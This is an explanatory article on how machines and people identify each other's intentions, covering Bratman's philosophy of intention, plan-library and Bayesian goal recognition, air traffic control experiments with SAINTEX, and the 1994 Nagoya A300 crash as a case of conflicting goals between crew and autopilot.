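# Identifying intentions in human-automation cooperation and in advice-giving systems

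## What it means to identify an intention

Identifying an intention is finding out what another agent means to do. An agent is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. People identify each other's intentions all the time, mostly without noticing. Doing so becomes an engineering problem when a person shares a task with an automated system, such as an autopilot or a help program, because each has to fit its actions to what the other is about to do. Research on how machines can identify people's intentions goes back to the 1970s. The tutorial slides of PAIR (2026), a meeting on plan, activity and intent recognition, prominently feature a 1978 paper by Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson in their history of the field. That paper drew on psychology and artificial intelligence. Philosophers of action later supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

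Much of the work concerns advice-giving systems, which recommend, warn or correct but leave the decision to the person. Such a system can hardly give good advice without some idea of what the person is trying to achieve.

### Desire, goal, plan and intention

People do not clearly distinguish desires, goals, plans and intentions in ordinary speech, and engineers often use "goal" and "intention" interchangeably. A desire is a wish for some outcome, without a commitment to pursue it. A goal is the outcome that a course of action is meant to achieve. A plan is a possibly incomplete set of steps for reaching a goal. An intention is a goal that an agent has committed to, together with at least a partial plan for reaching it. Clodic, Pacherie and colleagues (2017) start from much the same definition in *Key Elements for Human-Robot Joint Action*.

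The idea of commitment, which comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, helps distinguish intentions from desires. In an example from Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), a man wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, and he knows he can't do both. He can rationally want both, but it would be a mistake to *intend* both, because intentions have to fit together into a plan that he could carry out if his beliefs are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes a 1987 definition of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", which people tend to keep without reconsidering and which they reason from when they look for means. A desire doesn't become an intention by getting stronger, since even a person's strongest desire may have none of these features.

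Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance rather than deciding everything at the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, and there is often too little of it when the moment comes. People also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening but has not settled how to get from the hotel to the airport. Because he intends to fly, he has to solve that problem, and his other plans limit the solutions. He cannot take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. He could take a cab or a bus after the meeting, so he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. His wife can plan to meet him when he lands because he intends to come, rather than merely wanting to.

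An intention also resists revision. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds at the door that the tickets cost more than he expected. Reconsidering would take time, and he may have arranged other things around the evening, so it can be reasonable for him to go in even if he would have chosen differently after thinking again. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, had compared an intention to an interim report on what now seems best. Bratman thinks this comparison obscures the pressure to keep an intention once it is formed. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, turned the idea into a specification for artificial agents. They define how committed an agent is to a goal by the conditions under which it may drop that goal.

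Intentions are worth identifying because they are stable. If a travel assistant has recorded by Friday that its user intends to fly on Sunday, it can still use that information on Saturday. Intentions are also partial, which limits what a system can identify. If the traveller hasn't yet chosen between the cab and the bus, the assistant cannot identify his choice, either by inference or by asking. A person may also drop a stable intention in response to something the system did not observe, leaving its model of him out of date without any warning.

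Not every philosopher accepts Bratman's account. Michael Thompson, following Elizabeth Anscombe, denies that intending is a mental state. On his view, someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however little he has done so far. Others treat an intention as a kind of belief about what one is going to do. The objection that matters most for a machine, also recorded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people do some things spontaneously, for no particular reason, and it is not clear that a plan lies behind them. Bratman can allow that some intentional actions involve no intention in his sense. A program that looks for a plan behind every keystroke will therefore sometimes infer a plan that the user did not have.

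### Being told and working it out

Intention identification covers every way of finding out what an agent intends, including being told. Intention recognition is the narrower case in which the observer infers the intention from what the agent does or says. Inferring the whole plan is usually called plan recognition. A navigation program identifies a driver's destination when she types in the address, but it recognises her intention only if it infers it, for example by guessing from her first three turns that she is driving to work.

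The difficulty of recognizing an intention depends greatly on whether the observed agent is helping. Blaylock (2001), in *Retroactive Recognition of Interleaved Plans for Natural Language Dialogue*, describes the usual division. In keyhole recognition, the observed agent does not know or care that anyone is trying to work out its plans. One early program of this kind, by Huff and Lesser, monitored the commands that programmers typed into UNIX and inferred whether a programmer was, say, browsing code or compiling it. It used the result to interpret ambiguous commands and repair faulty ones. The programmers typed these commands to get their work done, not to help the program infer their plans.

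In intended recognition, the agent wants the observer to recognise its intention. Kautz, who developed a formal theory of plan recognition, credits the terms "keyhole" and "intended" to Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen. The main case of intended recognition is ordinary conversation. A traveller at a ticket counter who says "I have to be in Boston by nine" expects to hear about trains, though he has not asked a question or given an order. Israel and Sidner (1981), in *Recognizing Intended Meaning and Speakers’ Plans*, built their model around speakers' habit of stating a goal instead of a command and relying on the hearer to work out what response would meet it. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) argued in *Beyond question answering* that people bring this habit to the computer, and expect a question-answering system to respond to goals and plans they have not stated.

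A speaker's cooperation is evidence of what he intends. The clerk may assume that the traveller chose his words so that a clerk could work out what he wanted, and may therefore discard any reading that no clerk could be expected to reach. Someone watching a user's UNIX commands cannot make this assumption. In the hostile case, an agent tries to prevent recognition, as the commander of an enemy warship might.

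### Why one action fits several intentions

Even a cooperative speaker's intention can be hard to identify. Blaylock imagines someone asking a robot "Do you have a watch?" and gives the robot three possible replies: "Yes, it's 4:30", "Yes, it's a Rolex" and "Yes". Each is right in some setting. If the speaker has just looked at his bare wrist, he wants the time, and a plain "Yes" is rude. If he and a friend have been arguing about what sort of watches robots wear, he wants the make. In the third setting, the robot is trapped in a burning room with MacGyver, a television hero who escapes from danger by building devices out of household objects. MacGyver is already holding duct tape and a pencil and needs a watch for his device, so he only wants to hear "Yes", and telling him the time would be absurd.

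The words are the same in all three settings, so a program that parsed them perfectly would still have no grounds for choosing a reply. The three intentions are distinguished only by things outside the sentence, namely the glance at the wrist, the argument and the fire. The central difficulty of intention recognition is that an observer has to reason backwards from an action to the intention behind it, and several intentions can lead to the same action.

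Physical actions do not reliably reveal intentions either. Philosophers discuss a man who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern and keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to distinguish what someone intends from what he merely foresees: the man poisons the household intentionally, but what he intended was to pump the water. An observer who infers his goal from the result will be wrong. Any program that treats the outcome of a user's actions as the user's goal can make the same mistake.

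Bratman describes a player with equal skill in both hands who plays two video games at once, trying to hit a target in each. The machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets, and he knows it, but each is difficult to hit and trying for both improves his chance of hitting one. Anybody watching just one of his hands would say that he intends to hit that hand's target. Yet he would be irrational to intend to hit both, and his strategy is sensible. Bratman concludes that he intends neither hit as such and is only trying for each. Hugh McCann says that he does intend both, and that the demand for consistency can give way in such cases. Whichever of them is right, a recogniser built on the assumption that nobody pursues two incompatible aims would discard one of the player's aims and wrongly predict what he does next.

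A single action can also serve several intentions at once. Clodic and colleagues adopt Pacherie's division of intentions into three levels. Distal intentions concern the overall aim, proximal intentions fit the plan to the present situation, and motor intentions govern the fine detail of the movement. Someone who reaches for a block can have the distal intention of building a tower, the proximal intention of adding the block to the stack now, and the motor intention of closing her fingers on it. A robot that must keep its arm out of her way needs to identify the motor intention, while one that must fetch the next block needs to identify the distal intention.

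In experiments from the 1970s, which Blaylock summarises, Schmidt and his colleagues described a sequence of actions to subjects and asked them at certain points what they thought the actor was trying to do. Much was ambiguous, but the subjects gave a single hypothesis rather than listing the possibilities, and where detail was missing they kept it vague, as in "John is getting something to eat". When a later action contradicted the hypothesis, they replaced it. Most programs since then have instead held many hypotheses at once and discarded them as evidence came in. The human strategy is attractive for an adviser because a vague hypothesis may be enough for it to give useful help. For example, an adviser that knows only that John is getting something to eat can point out the kitchen, though it can't recommend a recipe.

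### The machine's intentions, and the two routes

So far the machine has been observing the person, but the person at the controls must also find out what the machine is about to do. With an autopilot, she needs to know what target it will keep steering for until something releases it, and what steps it still has to carry out. She can learn both without settling whether it has intentions in the full philosophical sense.

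Clodic and colleagues ask both what a robot must know about the person it works with and what the person must know to understand the robot. In their deliberately simple scenario, a human and a robot sit face to face and build a stack of four blocks in a fixed order, with a pyramid on top. Each can reach only some of the pieces. If a block falls on the far side of the table, the partner who can now reach it could put it on the stack or hand it back to the one who dropped it. Either action would serve the common goal, but if each partner expects the other to act, neither will pick up the block.

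Partners who share a goal may still be unsure which plan to follow, who does which part, and when. Each may also be unsure whether the other knows what they know, so even partners with identical plans can fail to coordinate, because neither can be sure the plans match. Shared background fills many of these gaps between two people, but does so far less reliably between a person and a robot. Clodic and colleagues observe that people often find robots disconcerting because they lack sound intuitions about what a robot can perceive or do. In some respects, it may be harder for the person to understand the robot than for the robot to understand the person.

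A human or a machine can identify the other's intention in two ways. One is to build an agent model, a representation of the other's goals, beliefs, abilities and habits. Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model in general terms as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent, such as its next action or current goal. The other way is direct communication, in which an agent states its intention in words, by a command or on a display, so that nobody has to infer it. An agent model requires computation and can be wrong, since the number of candidate plans may grow exponentially when actions combine in complicated ways. Direct communication takes effort from the sender and attention from the receiver, and in some settings there is no channel for it.

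The need to infer intentions often depends on whether agents have an agreed protocol for communicating or coordinating. Albrecht and Stone regard modelling as a key requirement for effective collaboration when there is no such protocol. Where one exists, inference has to be justified by what it adds.

The routes also overlap more than their definitions suggest. "Do you have a watch?" is a communication, but the robot still had to infer the intention behind it. "Please tell me the time" would have made that inference unnecessary. The more of the intention a speaker states, the less the listener has to infer, but a speaker with a partial plan can state only the part he has.

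### Why advice depends on the goal

If an adviser mistakes the user's goal, any advice based on that mistake is spoiled too. WIZARD, a help program from the early 1980s for the VAX/VMS operating system, shows how. According to Blaylock, it monitored what users typed and volunteered a hint when it detected an inefficient method. If a user copied a file and then deleted the original, WIZARD could suggest the rename command, which does the same in one step.

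That is good advice for a user who wanted to rename the file. But another user could type the same commands in the same order because she made the copy to try out some changes, kept the original in case they failed, and deleted it once they had worked. Renaming the file at the start would have left her without a backup, so the advice is wrong for her, although every statement in it about the operating system is true. The program cannot determine from the commands alone which of the two users it is dealing with.

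A user may also have no plan. According to Blaylock, Johnson thought plan recognition less important in tutoring programs than elsewhere, because a student faced with a problem may not be following a plan. Greer and Koehn saw more use for it, because students often have a faulty plan, and a tutor that recognises the plan can correct the fault. The two views suit different students, so a tutoring program has to find out whether a student has a plan before it looks for one to correct.

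## Why people and automation obstruct each other when intentions are unknown

When a help program mistakes the user's goal, the user can ignore its hint. Mistakes by a machine that acts on its own are harder to ignore, because they change the situation the person has to deal with. If an autopilot climbs while the pilot is trying to land, the pilot has to cope with the climb as well as the landing. Researchers study such cases to learn how two agents working on the same task come to obstruct each other, and how much less they would do so if each knew what the other intended.

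### Cooperation as the management of interference

Jean-Michel Hoc, a French psychologist who studied air traffic control and similar fast-moving work, based his account of cooperation on interference, by which he meant any effect, helpful or harmful, of one agent's activity on another's goals. In 1996, he defined cooperation by two conditions. Each agent pursues goals and can interfere with the other's goals, resources or procedures. Each also tries to manage that interference to make the other's work, or any common task, easier.

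Agents can cooperate in this sense without sharing a goal. Two drivers with different destinations cooperate at a motorway junction when one slows down to let the other in. Interference can also be useful, as when one agent checks another's work and catches a mistake. A machine meets Hoc's first condition just by acting where a person is also acting. It meets the second only if its designers made it respond to what the person is doing, and often they did not.

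Hoc divides the management of interference into three levels. At the level of action, agents deal with interference as it arises, so each has to identify the goal behind what the other is doing. At the level of planning, they build and update a common frame of reference, which covers the situation, their goals, their plan and who does what. At the level of meta-cooperation, each agent draws on models of itself and its partner built up over a longer time, including what the partner does well, does badly or cannot do.

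The higher levels make goal identification easier by reducing the number of intentions a controller has to choose between. Suppose she sees that her colleague has turned an aircraft ten degrees to the left. He may be steering it round a storm, keeping it clear of other traffic, or lengthening its path so that it arrives later. If they have agreed that he will space out the arrivals, he is probably lengthening its path. If she also knows from years of working beside him that he likes to start spacing early, she could have predicted the turn. Her model of her colleague is useful every time they work together, whereas her guess about one turn is useful for only a few minutes.

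Hoc and Carlier (2002), in *Role of a Common Frame of Reference in Cognitive Cooperation*, looked for this process in the conversation of two radar controllers. They put both in charge of one busy simulated sector, an artificial arrangement meant to show what a machine partner would need to do. From the recordings, they concluded that building and updating the common frame of reference was a crucial part of the work and helped the controllers detect and resolve interference implicitly. Hoc also studied the crews of two-seat fighter aircraft, who have no time for long conversations. They talked first to recall and confirm the plan, the division of tasks and the key decisions, before anyone acted.

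These people had much the same training and could take most of the frame for granted. *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes know-how, the ability to control part of a process, from know-how-to-cooperate, the ability to work with other agents who are also controlling it. An automatic system can have excellent know-how and no know-how-to-cooperate.

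### A correct solution to the wrong problem

In 2002, Hoc and Serge Debernard described a case in which a machine does its job correctly but still makes an air traffic controller's job harder. In air traffic control, a conflict is a prediction that aircraft will pass too close to each other. The controller is dealing with three aircraft, but the device that assists her can solve conflicts only between two.

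In one example of how this can go wrong, aircraft A and B are at the same altitude on crossing tracks and will pass too close in a few minutes. Aircraft C is flying alongside A, some miles to its right, and will pass safely behind B. The device detects the conflict between A and B and turns A to the right, so that A also passes behind B. This turn correctly resolves the conflict between A and B.

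The controller, however, sees the three aircraft as one problem, because C occupies the space to A's right. She had meant to turn B and leave the other two alone. Now A is converging on C, and she has a new conflict with less time to solve it. If she has already turned B, the two manoeuvres may also cancel each other out, as when two pedestrians step the same way to let each other pass.

Identifying the device's goal would not have helped the controller much, because both were trying to keep A and B apart. A recogniser that compared only their goals would have reported full agreement. Their intentions differed in the plan, because they had defined the scope of the problem differently.

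Knowledge at the higher levels would have helped more. If the controller and the device had shared a frame of reference that included C, the device could have ruled out the right turn. Even without that shared frame, a controller who knows that the device considers aircraft only in pairs can predict that it will overlook C, and resolve the conflict herself. AMANDA, a later system, had the controller define the problem before delegating it.

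### The SPECTRA experiments

*Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments with SPECTRA, a simulated air traffic control position, and SAINTEX, an expert system that detected and solved conflicts between aircraft. The first version of SAINTEX could solve only conflicts between two aircraft in level flight, by turning one of them and later putting it back on course. The paper calls these conflicts "shareable" because either the controller or SAINTEX could handle them. The controller handled all others.

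In the first experiment, nine qualified controllers each handled heavy traffic of 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, with about 20 conflicts, under three conditions. In one, the controller had no help. In explicit allocation, he chose which shareable conflicts to hand to SAINTEX and could take one back until the deadline for the machine's solution. In implicit allocation, a program allocated the shareable conflicts, and he could not change the allocation.

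Eight of the nine rated the unaided condition the most demanding on a standard workload questionnaire. Of those eight, four reported less workload with implicit allocation and four with explicit. The experimenters also measured safety, as the number of near misses divided by the number of conflicts, and economy, as the fuel used compared with the theoretical minimum. Performance was worse without help, and implicit allocation appeared to be the safest.

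The controllers nevertheless disliked it, because they could not overrule the allocation when SAINTEX's solution was not the best. Explicit allocation left them in charge, but besides solving conflicts they had to predict their own workload and decide what to hand over, which is normally the job of a second controller who plans the traffic.

The safety result is weaker than it looks. Lemoine and colleagues list the conditions as unaided, then explicit, then implicit, and do not mention varying the order. If they ran in that order, the controllers had the most practice by the time they reached implicit allocation. Using a different traffic scenario each time kept them from memorising one pattern, but not from getting better at using the equipment. Safety also improved as a larger share of conflicts went to SAINTEX, however they were allocated, so the advantage of implicit allocation may have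 come from handing over more conflicts rather than from choosing them well.

The implicit mode did not infer what the controller intended either. The program estimated the demands of the traffic, and when they passed a fixed maximum it gave SAINTEX the shareable conflict with the nearest deadline. That could be the conflict the controller was about to solve in his own way. In 1986, Greenstein and Revesman had suggested using a predictive model of the operator so that the machine could take the tasks he was not expected to do. Lemoine and colleagues found the idea enticing but hardly feasible, because human decisions are difficult to model. SPECTRA therefore compared ways of sharing out work, but did not establish whether a machine that recognised intentions would share it out better.

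The second experiment added the planning controller, who sorts incoming traffic and regulates the radar controller's load. Three pairs of controllers worked through three conditions, this time in a different order for each pair. In one condition they had no help. In another, the planning controller allocated conflicts. In the third, a program called PLAF allocated them, and the planning controller could reverse its decision. PLAF had its own screen, which showed about thirty minutes of predicted traffic and marked the periods when the radar controller would be overloaded.

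This arrangement was more popular. The radar controllers preferred to have the planning controller decide, since he had more information and had it earlier. The planning controller gave SAINTEX a conflict only if its solution worked and created no further conflicts, and only when the radar controller was overloaded. Requiring that the solution create no further conflicts is the precaution needed against the three-aircraft problem. The planning controllers still wanted to change the timing of an order or the way SAINTEX solved a conflict, and the controllers complained that its solutions made aircraft lose time and use more fuel.

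The second experiment also bears on complacency, which means checking an automatic system less than one should because it usually works. The radar controllers showed some warning signs. They tended to leave a conflict with SAINTEX because a colleague had put it there, and only one in three took the time to look at PLAF's screen. People can easily stop checking if they believe somebody else has checked. But the controllers also kept verifying what SAINTEX did with the third of the traffic they handed over, as they said they did with all their automatic equipment. These findings come from interviews and questionnaires with three pairs, in a simulation they knew to be an experiment, so they cannot show how carefully the controllers would check after a year of routine use.

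In a real control room, controllers overhear each other's exchanges with pilots and neighbouring sectors, which helps maintain their common frame of reference without effort. SPECTRA's designers accidentally removed this source of information by sending orders through the interface, so the controllers had to search the electronic flight strips for facts they would otherwise have overheard.

### Nagoya, 1994

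On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya in Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Oregon State University's *The Nagoya A300 Accident* presents the crash as an example of conflicting goals between the crew and the automatic flight system. The crew were trying to land while the system was carrying out a go-around, in which an aircraft abandons its landing and climbs away. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) lets readers follow both courses of action.

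| Seconds | What the pilots did | What the aircraft did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The first officer, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggered the go-around lever | It changed to go-around mode and thrust increased |
| 5–7 | The captain pointed out the mistake and said "disengage it" | It levelled off above the correct descent path |
| 13 | One of them engaged both autopilots, without any announcement on the recording | The autopilots began to fly the go-around |
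| 13–31 | The first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend | The autopilots moved the tailplane almost to its nose-up limit |
| 25 and 40 | The captain warned the first officer each time that they were in go-around mode | The mode stayed the same |
| 44 | The first officer disconnected the autopilots | The tailplane stayed where it was |
| 52 | The first officer was still struggling to get the nose down | An automatic stall protection added thrust, which pushed the nose up |
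| 58 | The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward | It began to climb |
| 66 | The captain gave up the landing and added thrust | It climbed steeply and lost speed |
| 86–100 | The pilots could not recover control | It stalled, dived and hit the ground |

The pilots and the autopilots were moving different parts of the tail. The control wheel moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilots could also tilt the whole tailplane, which has about three times the area of the elevators. As the first officer pushed the wheel, the autopilots tilted the tailplane further the other way to keep to their programmed climb. For a time the two effects cancelled out and the aircraft flew level, so its path showed little of how far out of balance it had become.

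The crew knew at least part of what the automation was doing. The captain noticed at once that the first officer had triggered the lever, and later warned him twice that they were in go-around mode. The Commission considered three possible reasons why the captain nevertheless kept telling the first officer to push. The captain may not have realised that the autopilots were on, he may have believed that the first officer had already cancelled the go-around, or he may have thought, from his experience on the Boeing 747, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot by hand.

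In Hoc's terms, these are failures at different levels. If the captain did not know the autopilots were on, he was wrong about who was doing what, which is part of the common frame of reference. If he thought a pilot could overpower them, he had a faulty model of his partner. Only the belief that the first officer had cancelled the go-around is a mistake about the machine's current goal, and the captain's own warnings make it unlikely that he believed this for long. He had identified the goal but did not understand the plan, which was to climb by moving the tailplane against whatever the pilot did with the wheel.

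The crew also did not know how to change the system's goal. To leave go-around mode, they had to select new modes for both the lateral and the vertical path. The Commission inferred that they had pressed only the landing-mode button, which was not enough. The first officer did not tell the captain that the mode would not change or that the wheel was unusually hard to move, so the two pilots did not share an understanding of the situation either.

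The autopilots had no representation of what the first officer wanted. By Hoc's definition they were not cooperating, since nothing in them managed the interference. A very simple rule would have changed that. Airbus had already issued a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet, but had classed it as recommended rather than mandatory, and China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. Such a rule requires almost no intention recognition, because a hard push is good enough evidence that the pilot wants something else, whether that is to land, level off or avoid something.

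The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed the missing modification as one of twelve factors that caused the accident, in a chain or in combination. Others included the design of the lever, unclear manuals, poor coordination between the pilots, and the lack of a warning that the tailplane and elevators were working against each other. It is fair to say that the crash began with a conflict of goals, but that leaves out most of what the Commission thought needed fixing.

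### Automation surprises

Nagoya was an extreme case of a problem that pilots often met in milder forms. Researchers call these episodes automation surprises (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). The automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) collects questions that pilots asked when they described such incidents, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A pilot who asks these questions is trying to identify the system's intention and failing.

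A surprise begins well before the crew notices it. A pilot may enter something in the wrong mode, or the system may change mode by itself in response to its internal logic and sensor readings. From then on, what the crew expects the aircraft to do diverges from what it has been set to do. Woods and Sarter found that crews generally noticed this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays, when it flew past the point where it should have started to descend or straight through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover.

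They found the risk greatest when three conditions occurred together: the system acted without an immediately preceding instruction, users had gaps in their understanding of how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next. Only the feedback about what it would do next directly concerns stated intention. The gaps in understanding concern the agent model, and they make any statement of intention harder to use. At Nagoya, the captain correctly read the go-around mode on the display but did not know what followed from it.

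Woods and Sarter drew on pilot surveys, incident reports and simulator studies. The simulator studies gave direct evidence that the automation's design and its users' training led to breakdowns in coordination. In ordinary flying, these breakdowns happened occasionally. Most had no significant consequences, and only a few contributed to accidents. The research provides much better evidence of how surprises arise than of how often a hidden intention, rather than fatigue or an unusual situation, was what mattered.

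Designers often answered that the equipment had performed as designed. Woods and Sarter thought this missed the point, because the crew and the automation have to work as a team, and the team can fail even when neither has broken down. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, reported that surprises were still a significant safety concern two decades later, and that researchers still disagreed about how to explain them. Some start from what the individual pilot should have understood, while others look at how people make sense of a situation together with their equipment. On the second view, telling the pilot what the autopilot intends is only part of a remedy, because he still has to connect it with everything else that is going on.

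Hoc, Young and Blosseville (2009), in *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, applied the framework to cars. They treat the driver and the automation as separate agents with their own goals, which may usefully check each other or conflict. A lane-keeping system that steers back towards the middle of the lane helps a driver who has drifted but obstructs one who is moving over to give a cyclist more room, even though the car's position may be identical in both cases. Hoc and colleagues suggest that many of the psychological problems with automation in cars come from poor communication between driver and machine. This is a proposal for research rather than an experimental result, though it fits the pattern in aviation.

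### If every intention were known

We can test how central intentions are by imagining that the person and the machine always know exactly what the other intends, and seeing which difficulties remain. The answer depends partly on how much an intention includes. If it is only a goal, the controller in the three-aircraft case and the captain at Nagoya already knew the machine's intention, and knowing it did not prevent trouble in either case. If it includes every step of the plan, both cases look much more like failures to identify an intention. But the claim that intentions are central becomes less informative, because knowing the machine's intention would mean knowing nearly everything about how it works.

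Even complete knowledge of each other's intentions would not settle a disagreement. In the SPECTRA experiments, controllers could see on the flight strips the order that SAINTEX proposed to give, but they still objected to implicit allocation because they could not change it. Flemisch and colleagues list the predictability of each side's intentions as one of several attributes of good cooperation, and list the resolution of conflicts between intentions separately. When intentions conflict, somebody must have the authority to decide and a practical way to use it.

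Complacency would remain even if people knew what a system intended to do. It might get worse, because a clear statement of a sensible plan may encourage people to skip checking that the system has carried it out. A controller who reads that SAINTEX will turn an aircraft to avoid a conflict still has to verify that the turn works, especially as SAINTEX took no account of weather or military zones.

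Knowing intentions would not restore lost skill either. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts her argument that people who lack the skill to do a job would not know what to look for when monitoring a machine that does it, and would be useless if they had to take over. Even if an autopilot announced a minute in advance that it intended to hand back control, a pilot who had forgotten how to fly by hand would be no better able to take over.

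Knowing the machine's intentions would remove only part of the workload. People would no longer have to work out what the machine is trying to do, but they would still have to deal with the aircraft and read about the machine's intentions. Woods and Sarter describe a tendency for the demands of monitoring and communication to rise just when a situation becomes unusual or hurried. A display that explains the machine's plans in full is easy to follow on a quiet flight but may go unread when time is short. PLAF's screen had a similar problem. It was informative, but so dense that controllers found it hard to read.

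Poor feedback overlaps most with unknown intentions. A system that shows what it will do next is both giving feedback and communicating an intention, and many automation surprises would not happen if crews had this information and took it in. But people also need to know the state of the world and how the machine's actions have affected it. After the first officer at Nagoya disconnected the autopilots, they no longer had any goal for him to identify. But the tailplane was still almost at its nose-up limit, and he received no warning of this.

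## How a machine infers intentions from actions

The first officer's push on the control wheel at Nagoya was evidence of what he wanted, but the autopilots did not use it. To use such evidence, a machine needs knowledge of how people pursue their goals. Designers have supplied this knowledge as a stored list of plans, as probabilities, and as a model of the task from which the machine can work out plans itself. Many of the resulting programs infer the goal but not the steps towards it, a task researchers call goal recognition.

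### Matching actions to a plan library

A plan library is a stored set of goals, each with the steps that achieve it. In 1986, Henry Kautz and James Allen proposed that a program with such a library should look for the fewest top-level goals that explain all the actions it has observed. A top-level goal is one that is not a step towards another goal in the library.

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, explains the method with a library of four goals. To go hiking, a person goes to the woods. To go hunting, he gets a gun and goes to the woods. To rob a bank, he gets a gun and goes to the bank. To cash a cheque, he just goes to the bank.

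Suppose the program sees a man get a gun. According to the library, hunters and bank robbers get guns, but the man might be neither; he might be a collector. To reach a conclusion, the program has to assume that the library is complete, so that every action it sees belongs to some plan in the library. It can then infer that the man is going hunting or robbing a bank. Kautz's theory lets it conclude only what all the simplest explanations have in common, so it does not have to choose between the two yet, but it can predict that the man will go either to the woods or to a bank.

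The man then goes to the bank. He could be on a hunting trip and also cashing a cheque, but a single robbery would explain both actions, so the program infers a robbery. If other information rules out a robbery, the program infers the two separate goals instead. Kautz compares this to medical diagnosis, where a doctor may look for the smallest set of diseases that explains all of a patient's symptoms.

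Preferring the fewest goals is reasonable because actions a person takes in quick succession often serve the same goal, but it fails when they don't. This program will classify a man who cashes a cheque on his way to go hunting as a bank robber. It also cannot take into account that far more people cash cheques than rob banks. Kautz concedes that a major strength of probabilistic methods is that they can treat some plans as more likely than others from the start. According to *Automatic Generation of Plan Libraries for Plan Recognition Performance Evaluation*, Charniak and Goldman went further and argued that plan recognition is largely a problem of inference under uncertainty.

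The library is also a limitation, because somebody has to write down every way of achieving every goal. Kautz therefore recommends the method for stereotyped behaviour rather than for anything unusual. Allen's earlier program could build new plans by linking actions so that the effects of one made the next possible. Kautz decided against this because it allows infinitely many plans, and he had no way to control the search.

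### Weighing intentions by probability

Bayesian inference takes into account both how common a goal is and how well it explains what the person did. It combines them in one formula:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The prior, P(goal), is the probability of the goal before the machine has seen any actions. The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products still have to be scaled to add up to one. Very few people rob banks, so the prior for a robbery is tiny, and the man with the gun is probably a hunter who needed cash.

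An assistant on an airliner might try to infer whether the crew intend to continue to their destination, divert because of the weather, or divert because a passenger is sick. In this example, the crew first look up the weather at a nearby airport and then ask about hospitals there. The numbers in the example are invented.

| Intention | Prior | Likelihood of the weather look-up | Probability after the look-up | Likelihood of asking about hospitals | Probability after both |
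|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Divert for weather | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Divert for a sick passenger | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.17 | 0.7 | 0.64 |

For the weather look-up, the assistant multiplies each prior by its likelihood and gets 0.07, 0.12 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.23, gives about 0.30, 0.52 and 0.17. A diversion for weather is now the most probable intention, though only slightly more likely than not. When the crew ask about hospitals, the assistant repeats the calculation with these results as the new priors. The probability of a sick passenger, initially the least likely explanation, rises to 0.64.

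The answer depends heavily on the priors. If only 2% of crews in this situation had a sick passenger and 78% meant to continue, the same two actions would make a weather diversion most likely, at 0.56, with a sick passenger at 0.26. The calculation also treats the two actions as independent once the intention is fixed. If the crew asked about hospitals only because that question follows the weather item on a checklist, it is much weaker evidence of a sick passenger than the likelihood of 0.7 suggests.

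The assistant assigns a probability to each intention. Whether 0.64 is high enough to act on depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the formula does not include.

### The noisily rational person

People can write down the likelihood of each action under each goal only if the task is very small. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) instead calculates the likelihoods from a model of how people plan. The model takes a goal and predicts which actions a person with that goal would probably choose. Bayes' rule then uses these predictions to infer the goal from the person's actions.

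The approach relies on a principle of rationality. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (2019) states it as the tendency of people to act optimally, as far as their knowledge and motor skills allow. Since people also make mistakes and take detours, Baker and colleagues modelled a noisily rational agent, which usually takes the cheapest course but sometimes takes another, and does so less often the more it costs. In a simple form:

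P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here the cost of an action is the total cost of reaching the goal if the person begins with that action, and β sets how rational the person is. When β is 0, all actions are equally likely, and when β is large, the person almost always takes the lowest-cost action.

For example, a woman leaving her office can turn left or right. The canteen is 10 steps away if she turns left and 14 if she turns right, and the distances to the library are the reverse. With β at 0.5, the model gives her a probability of 0.88 of turning left if she wants the canteen and 0.12 if she wants the library. If she turns left and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she is going to the canteen is 0.88. The model needs only a map and the two goals, with no prewritten plan for either destination.

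Baker and colleagues tested the idea with animations of an agent moving through simple mazes. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put. Each straight move or pause carried a penalty of one unit, and each diagonal move a penalty of about 1.4. In three experiments, people judged the agent's goal while it was still moving, judged it afterwards, or predicted what it would do next. The researchers compared these judgments with several versions of the model and concluded that people infer goals in an approximately rational way, at least in displays this simple. This supports the model as an account of how observers reason, but it does not show that people behave as the model predicts, which a machine watching real people also needs.

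### Working out the plans instead of storing them

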